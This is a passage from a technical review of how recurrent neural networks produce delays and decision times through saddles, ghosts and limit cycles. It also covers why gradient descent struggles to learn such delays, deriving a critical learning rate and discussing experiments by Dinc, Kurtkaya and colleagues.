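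The starting state matters most at a saddle. With h = 0.01, starting 0.01 closer to the favoured outcome shortens the time from 4.6 to 3.9. Starting 0.01 further away puts the state exactly on the boundary, where it would stay forever without noise, and a slightly larger shift reverses the choice. The same shifts change the accumulation time by only 1%, and they hardly change the time to pass a ghost if the state starts well upstream.

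Noise also affects decision time differently in each kind of slow region. At the saddle, if the state starts exactly on the boundary and h = 0, reducing the noise tenfold adds about 2.3 time units. For accumulation between bounds at −1 and 1, the mean time is (1/h) tanh(h/g²), where g is the strength of the noise. With h = 0.01 and g = 0.1, this is 76, compared with 100 without noise. At h = 0 it becomes 1/g², so reducing the noise tenfold makes the decision take a hundred times as long. At a ghost, noise hardly changes the mean time until g reaches about h^(3/4).

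Errors that are slower than correct responses also suggest a saddle. When the input is constant and accumulation starts midway between fixed bounds, errors and correct responses take the same time on average. But accumulation can produce slower errors if the strength of the evidence varies between trials.

### The missing trained network

Nobody appears to have shown that a ghost sets a free reaction time in a trained network. In the rank-two network of Dinc and colleagues, a ghost delays each of the two answers, but the task fixes the delay and the cue always has the same strength. The network in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* comes closer in that varying the strength of a constant sensory input creates and removes pairs of fixed points. Ghosts should exist just past the two input values at which pairs vanish, but they would affect the decision only if the state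 passes through them on its way to a choice.

*Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* describes a promising kind of network for this test. The network learns through reinforcement learning when to stop gathering evidence, so its response times can vary with the stimulus. An analyst would need to search for fixed points with the stimulus held on at many strengths, and check whether the undecided state disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation or turns into a saddle. If it disappears, response times at strengths just above the bifurcation should follow the inverse square root law.

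## Training a network to form a ghost

To make a ghost that produces a long delay, training has to bring the scale parameter r close to zero without making it negative, because at negative r the fixed points return and block the state. Dinc and colleagues studied how gradient descent does this in the simplest case, where they trained the equation dx/dt = r + x² itself on the delayed-activation task, with r as the only adjustable parameter. Their analysis predicts sudden improvement and a kind of failure that more training can't repair, and they found both in networks.

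### The loss of the one-parameter model

As before, the state starts at x = 0, the output should switch from 0 to 1 at time T, and the trial ends at 2T. With a very high threshold and an instant switch, the output switches at t* = π/(2√r). The loss is the squared difference between output and target, integrated over the trial. Since both are 0 or 1, the loss equals the total time the output is wrong.

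An output that switches too early is wrong from t* to T, and one that switches too late is wrong from T to t*. Either way the loss is |T − t*|. But if the switch would come after 2T, the trial ends first. The output is then wrong for the whole second half, and the loss is T however small r is. The ideal value of r, at which t* = T, is r* = π²/(4T²), and t* reaches 2T when r is a quarter of that. So

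L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| for r ≥ r*/4, and L(r) = T for r < r*/4.

At each step, gradient descent changes r by −α dL/dr, where α is the learning rate. The slope dL/dr is π/(4r^(3/2)) above r*, the same with a minus sign between r*/4 and r*, and zero below r*/4. For T = 100, r* is 0.000247 and the loss looks like this:

| r/r* | Switching time t* | Loss | Slope dL/dr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6 | 68.4 | 6,400 |
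| 4 | 50 | 50 | 25,300 |
| 2 | 70.7 | 29.3 | 71,600 |
| just above 1 | 100 | 0 | 203,000 |
| just below 1 | 100 | 0 | −203,000 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 41.4 | −573,000 |
| below 0.25 | over 200 | 100 | 0 |

### Plateau, drop and oscillation

Dinc and colleagues started the model at 10r* with α = 10⁻¹⁰. The loss fell very slowly at first and then dropped abruptly around epoch 1,500, where an epoch is a single update of r.

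If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous change, r^(5/2) falls by 5πα/8 per epoch. Going from 10r* to r* should then take about 1,535 epochs, which agrees with the simulation. The first 1,500 epochs halve the loss, from 68.4 to 34.2, and the last 35 remove the rest. Training speeds up because each step makes r smaller, which makes the slope steeper and the next step larger.

The model then fails to settle because the slope jumps from −203,000 to 203,000 at this minimum, rather than shrinking to zero as it would at an ordinary smooth minimum. Every step near r* therefore stays at about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 8% of r*, and the switching time keeps jumping back and forth by about 4 time units. A smaller learning rate makes these jumps smaller but lengthens the plateau in the same proportion.

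### The critical learning rate

A larger learning rate can throw r from the minimum into the flat region, which Dinc and colleagues call the no-learning zone. The slope there is exactly zero, so r never moves again. A step that starts just above r* lowers r by α times 2T³/π², and the flat region begins ¾r* below the minimum. The critical learning rate α* makes the two equal:

α* · 2T³/π² = ¾ · π²/(4T²), so α* = 3π⁴/(32T⁵).

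For T = 100 this is about 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. In simulations, training failed at learning rates of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and above.

Below α*, a model that starts above r*/4 stays out of the flat region, because steps from further above r* are smaller and end higher, and steps from below r* increase r. According to Dinc and colleagues, every rate at or above α* eventually leads into the flat region, but iterating the update rule shows a small exception. At rates up to about 3% above α*, r can settle into a repeating cycle of three values, near 0.99r*, 1.76r* and 1.43r*. The output then switches at about 100, 75 and 84 in turn, so the model avoids the flat region but doesn't learn the delay.

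The critical rate α* scales as 1/T⁵, because the target r* shrinks as 1/T² and the slope at the minimum grows as T³. Doubling the delay T therefore lowers the critical rate by a factor of 32.

Most training code averages the error over time instead of summing it. Dividing the loss by T also divides its slope by T, so the critical rate becomes T times larger, 3π⁴/(32T⁴), or 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ for T = 100. The exponent of T changes from −5 to −4, but the largest safe change in r stays the same. Averaging over the whole trial, which lasts 2T, doubles the constant. Comparisons of measured exponents must account for whether the loss was summed or averaged.

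Training also takes longer when the delay is long. From a fixed starting value r₀ far above r*, the model needs about 8r₀^(5/2)/(5πα) epochs to reach the minimum. If α has to fall by a factor of 32 when the delay doubles, the number of epochs rises by the same factor. The runs of Dinc and colleagues don't show this increase because their starting value, 10r*, gets smaller as T grows.

### A sudden drop without a bifurcation

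During the drop in loss, r falls from 10r* to r*. It stays positive and so never reaches the saddle-node bifurcation at r = 0, which means that no fixed points appear or vanish. Bifurcations can also cause sudden drops, as when the cue-discrimination network first acquired an attractor for each answer. An analyst can't tell from the loss curve alone whether a bifurcation occurred.

Training can fail without a bifurcation. A step from just above r* makes r negative only if the step is larger than r*, which requires a learning rate above (4/3)α*. Between α* and (4/3)α*, the model gets stuck at a positive r, where the ghost still exists but is so slow that the trial ends before the state leaves it. Above (4/3)α*, a step can make r negative and create an attractor that holds the state forever.

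A longer trial would distinguish the two kinds of failure, because the output would eventually switch if r were positive but would stay at 0 however long the trial lasted if r were negative. In the positive case, training on the longer trial would again have a gradient to follow.

At a low learning rate, the rank-one network trained by Dinc and colleagues formed its ghost without going through a saddle-node bifurcation. When they raised the rate, the network did go through one, and training failed because the gradient was then practically zero.

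### From one parameter to a network

In a network, training changes the weights and biases, and r changes as a result. If the loss depends on the weights only through r, the chain rule gives the change in r per step as

Δr = −α |∇r|² dL/dr,

where ∇r is the list of derivatives of r with respect to every weight and bias. Dinc and colleagues leave out the factor |∇r|² when they equate this update with that of the one-parameter model. It means that the network's critical rate should be α* divided by |∇r|², which differs between networks and changes during training.

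They don't expect networks to follow the formula for α*, because the weights can also change the curvature at the ghost. The formula's values don't fit their own networks either. The rank-one networks had to wait ten time constants, for which the formula gives an α* of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 0.002 if the loss is an average over the trial, but many of them learned at a rate of 0.02.

The qualitative predictions were more accurate. The rank-one network showed the sudden drop, the oscillation and the failure at high rates. Unlike the one-parameter model, it eventually stopped oscillating and reduced its loss further, while the curve around its ghost became sharper.

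The critical learning rate was nearly 100 times as high without the limit on rank. Rank may not explain the whole difference, because the rank-one networks had a fixed output threshold and steepness, while the full-rank networks could train their output weights.

In a second experiment, Dinc and colleagues gave networks of nine different ranks, from 1 to 100, the same kind of trainable output. Networks of higher rank learned in fewer epochs, and the full-rank networks made their sudden improvement up to 100 times sooner than the rank-one networks. At a very high learning rate, few networks learned, and all of those had a rank of at least 10. But the initial weights also depended on the rank. With the stated settings, a typical recurrent weight started ten times smaller at rank one than at full rank. Dinc and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence may explain some of the difference in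 speed. Training low-rank networks with initial weights typically as large as those of the full-rank networks would show how much.

### Recovering by lowering the output confidence

The slope in the flat region is exactly zero only because the output switches instantly. In the rank-one networks, the output is σ(c(κ − 1)), where the output confidence c sets how sharply it switches. When c is finite, the output is never exactly 0, so a small change in the weights still changes it slightly.

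The output's sensitivity to κ depends on c. Suppose the state is stuck at κ = −1. With c = 10, the output is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and its slope with respect to κ is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. With c = 1, the output is 0.12 and the slope is 0.10, about five million times larger than the slope with c = 10. The second network's output is still wrong, but it is less saturated, so the slope is large enough for gradient descent to correct it.

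Dinc and colleagues tested this on 100 rank-one networks, which they trained for 6,000 epochs with c = 10 and a learning rate of 0.02. At some point during training, 74 of them learned the task, but 48 ended in the no-learning zone, with an accuracy below 0.5 over the last 50 epochs, so at least 22 networks learned the task and then lost it. When the researchers lowered c and continued training, the average gradient and accuracy of the 48 rose, and the networks relearned the task.

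In the one-parameter model, training worked best with c around 0.1. At much lower values, the output was wrong because it could no longer switch clearly between 0 and 1. Making c trainable doesn't reliably prevent a network from getting stuck, since one rank-one network with a trainable c still did.

The researchers also trained full-rank networks on the cue-discrimination task under conditions closer to ordinary training, with batches of trials, noise, random starting states and the Adam optimiser. They divided the output weights by the sum of their absolute values so that the network couldn't regain confidence by enlarging them. After 10,000 epochs at a high learning rate, they lowered and fixed the confidence. These networks then reached higher accuracy, in some cases perfect, than networks whose confidence remained trainable. Very low confidence again prevented lasting success.

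### Not the usual vanishing gradient

The best-known cause of vanishing gradients in recurrent networks is saturation, where the slope of tanh is close to zero. Backpropagation computes how a weight change at an early time step affects the error at a late one by multiplying the Jacobians of the steps in between. When many units are saturated, this product shrinks towards zero.

In the one-parameter model, the state stays sensitive to r. Near the centre of the ghost, x is about rt, so a small change in r shifts x by t times as much. The gradient vanishes at the output, which stays 0 whether x is slightly larger or smaller. Dinc and colleagues also examined a full-rank network that had become stuck on the match-to-sample task. Most of its units were outside the saturated range of tanh, so saturated units don't explain its vanishing gradient.

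However, the output function itself is saturated, so the failure is closer to the familiar problem than the contrast suggests. Changing the loss function might therefore help. The gradient of a squared error contains the slope of σ, which is tiny when the network is confidently wrong. That slope cancels under cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises confident errors heavily, so the gradient stays large. Dinc and colleagues leave other loss functions to future work.

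### Slow points or limit cycles

The one-parameter model can produce a delay only with a ghost, but a network can also use a limit cycle whose period is longer than the trial. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues compared the two mechanisms in about 80,000 trained networks.

Most of these networks were full-rank, with 100 units and a time constant of 10 ms. In the delayed cue-discrimination task, a cue appeared on one of two input channels for 30 ms, followed by a delay of up to 400 ms. The network then had to respond on the matching output channel for 50 ms. In some runs, the outputs also had to return to zero for 50 ms after the response. Another 1,600 networks, of rank two, learned the delayed-activation task.

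Kurtkaya and colleagues first adapted the ghost model to a delay T_d and a response window T_r of different lengths, averaging the error separately over each. If the response window is much shorter than the delay, the critical rate is about π⁴T_r/(4T_d⁵). The exponent is −5 despite the averaging because a network that is only a little late misses the response window altogether, so the flat region begins closer to the minimum. With a delay of 200 ms and a response window of 50 ms, the flat region begins at 0.64r* instead of 0.25r*.

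Their model of a limit cycle is x = sin(2πft), with the frequency f as the trainable parameter. The output is 0 during the first half of the cycle and 1 during the second, so the correct frequency is 1/(2T_d). This model also has a sharp minimum and a flat region, but its critical rate is 1/(24T²) when the delay and response both last T, and about T_r/(4T_d³) for long delays. Ghosts should therefore become impossible to learn at shorter delays than limit cycles.

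The difference arises because the delay is proportional to 1/√r at a ghost and to 1/f on a cycle. Since r varies smoothly with the weights, a small change in the weights changes r in proportion, and the steeper law applies. If training could adjust √r directly, the ghost's critical rate would be π²/(8T²) for equal windows, with the same exponent as the cycle's.

Kurtkaya and colleagues measured the exponents by estimating the longest delay that networks could learn at each learning rate and fitting a power law. They trained for more epochs at low learning rates. The table gives β, where the critical learning rate is proportional to the delay to the power −β. In the last row there was no delay, and they varied the length of the response window instead.

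| Boundary | Predicted β | Measured β |
|---|---|---|
| Slow points | 4 to 5 | 4.05 ± 0.10 |
| Any solution, no post-response period | 2 to 3 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |
| Any solution, 50 ms post-response period | 2 to 3 | 2.65 ± 0.23 |
| Any solution, no delay | none given | 0.38 ± 0.02 |

With β = 2.72, a learning rate ten times lower allows a delay about 2.3 times as long. The small exponent in the last row supports the idea that the task's difficulty comes from the delay, since producing a long response without one required little change in the learning rate.

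The results agree well with theory, but less strictly than the small errors suggest. To stop networks from always answering 0, the researchers trained them with a weighted mean squared error that emphasises the response. The theoretical models weight the two windows differently, and a change in normalisation can shift an exponent by one. The slow-point law also applies mainly to short delays. Beyond about 100 ms, slow points were rarer than it predicts, presumably because limit cycles replaced them.

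The learning rate and the delay together determine whether a network tends to learn slow points or a limit cycle. Both occur at low rates and short delays, but only limit cycles remain at higher rates or longer delays. If the rate or delay increases further, networks don't learn the task. For example, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained a rank-two network to wait 75 ms, using three learning rates. It failed at a rate of 1, formed a limit cycle at 0.01 and used slow points at 0.0001. The mechanism can also change during training. Another rank-two network had a line of slow points at epoch 40,000, which had begun to curve by epoch 67,000 and had become a limit cycle by epoch 130,000.

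Training with a post-response period almost eliminated slow points. This is probably because a state that leaves a ghost usually ends at an attractor, where the output stays on, while a state on a cycle returns to where the output is 0.

Both mechanisms make the units become active in a similar sequence within a trial, so the researchers let each trained network run long after the trial and classified it by how much of the variation in its activity was slow. This test separates networks that keep oscillating from networks that settle, but it doesn't identify ghosts. A network that kept each cue at a stable fixed point during the delay would also settle and be classified as a slow-point network. The exponent of 4.05 is therefore indirect evidence for ghosts. The trained networks are public, so anyone could find out how many of the settled networks have a ghost by searching them for minima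 of q and calculating the eigenvalues there.

### Full-rank networks

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, tested whether learning in a larger network reduces to one variable near a bifurcation. They built tanh networks of 32 units, each with one of five kinds of bifurcation, including the saddle-node. They calculated how the state at every time step responds to a change in each weight and bias. As a network approached its saddle-node, this response grew and concentrated in a single pattern, which the reduced equation predicted with decreasing error.

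The result supports the one-variable approach, but the networks were designed to contain one isolated bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown warn that the reduction can fail if several bifurcations lie close together, the slow direction interacts strongly with other directions, or the input changes. They also note that a change in a slow manifold can produce a similar burst of sensitivity, so such a burst doesn't prove that a bifurcation has occurred.

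In a second experiment, the network had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and follow a closed orbit from others. Around step 8,800 the fixed-point error fell suddenly while the orbit error rose, and the orbit took much longer to learn. Both errors change the weights mainly through the same sensitive pattern, so an update that reduces one error can increase the other. The reduced theory correctly predicted whether each error would rise or fall at most of these sudden changes, but was far off at a few.

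Hazelden and Shea-Brown then tried to stabilise training by rescaling the updates in the most sensitive directions. The large jumps in the loss remained when they corrected one direction but disappeared when they corrected three. A theory with a single r would not have predicted this. They did not identify what each of the three directions does.

A full-rank network can also avoid slow regions. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained ordinary networks on three standard tasks, including one with a delayed output. They then trained new networks on the same tasks, with a penalty when the earlier networks' activity could be predicted linearly from the new networks' activity. The new networks solved the tasks by storing information in constantly changing patterns of activity rather than in fixed points or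 slow manifolds. The difficulty of learning a ghost is therefore an obstacle to one solution to these tasks, the one that standard training favours.

*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a similar choice between solutions in linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. Gradient descent from small weights produced a rank-one network that held the number in one slowly decaying direction. Networks optimised for low total activity passed the number through a chain of many directions and amplified it shortly before the response, which made them more sensitive to noise. The delay in such a chain is the sum of many fast steps, so training has no single r to adjust.

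### Other optimisers and gated networks

The formula for α* assumes plain gradient descent. Dinc and colleagues point out that momentum, which adds part of each previous update to the next, can carry r past the minimum. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, a steady gradient produces steps ten times larger, so the critical rate should fall by at most about a factor of ten and the exponent should stay the same. Kurtkaya and colleagues used this setting for their large comparison and still measured exponents in the predicted ranges.

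Adam differs because it divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Dinc and colleagues warn that this enlarges the steps on the plateau and can make training unstable near r*, but they don't derive a critical rate. A rough estimate for the one-parameter model assumes that every step has a size of about α, whatever the slope. Then r reaches the flat region when α exceeds ¾r*, or 3π²/(16T²). This gives an exponent of −2, whether or not the loss is divided by T. Real Adam steps can be several times larger when the gradient grows suddenly, but this changes only the constant. The full-rank networks that got stuck under Adam show that the flat region remains a problem, but they don't test the exponent because they all had the same delay.

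For gated networks such as GRUs and LSTMs, Kurtkaya and colleagues only suggest that adjustable time constants might avoid the power law. A small calculation supports the idea. Suppose a gate multiplies the speed everywhere by e^w, where w is trainable and r is fixed, which is roughly how a nearly closed sigmoid gate behaves. Doubling any delay then requires lowering w by ln 2, or 0.69. With the loss divided by T, the slope at the minimum is 1, so the critical learning rate is 0.69 for every T. However, a network with longer time constants responds more slowly to everything, as Kurtkaya and colleagues also mention.

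A real GRU has many gates that depend on its state and input, so training may not produce this solution. Besides the failures on the remembered-target task mentioned earlier, Gu and colleagues report that gradient instability made LSTMs with ReLU units untrainable. Neither result shows how the critical learning rate depends on the delay. Training GRUs on the cue-discrimination task, over the range of learning rates and delays that Kurtkaya and colleagues used, would allow a direct comparison with the measured exponent of 2.72.
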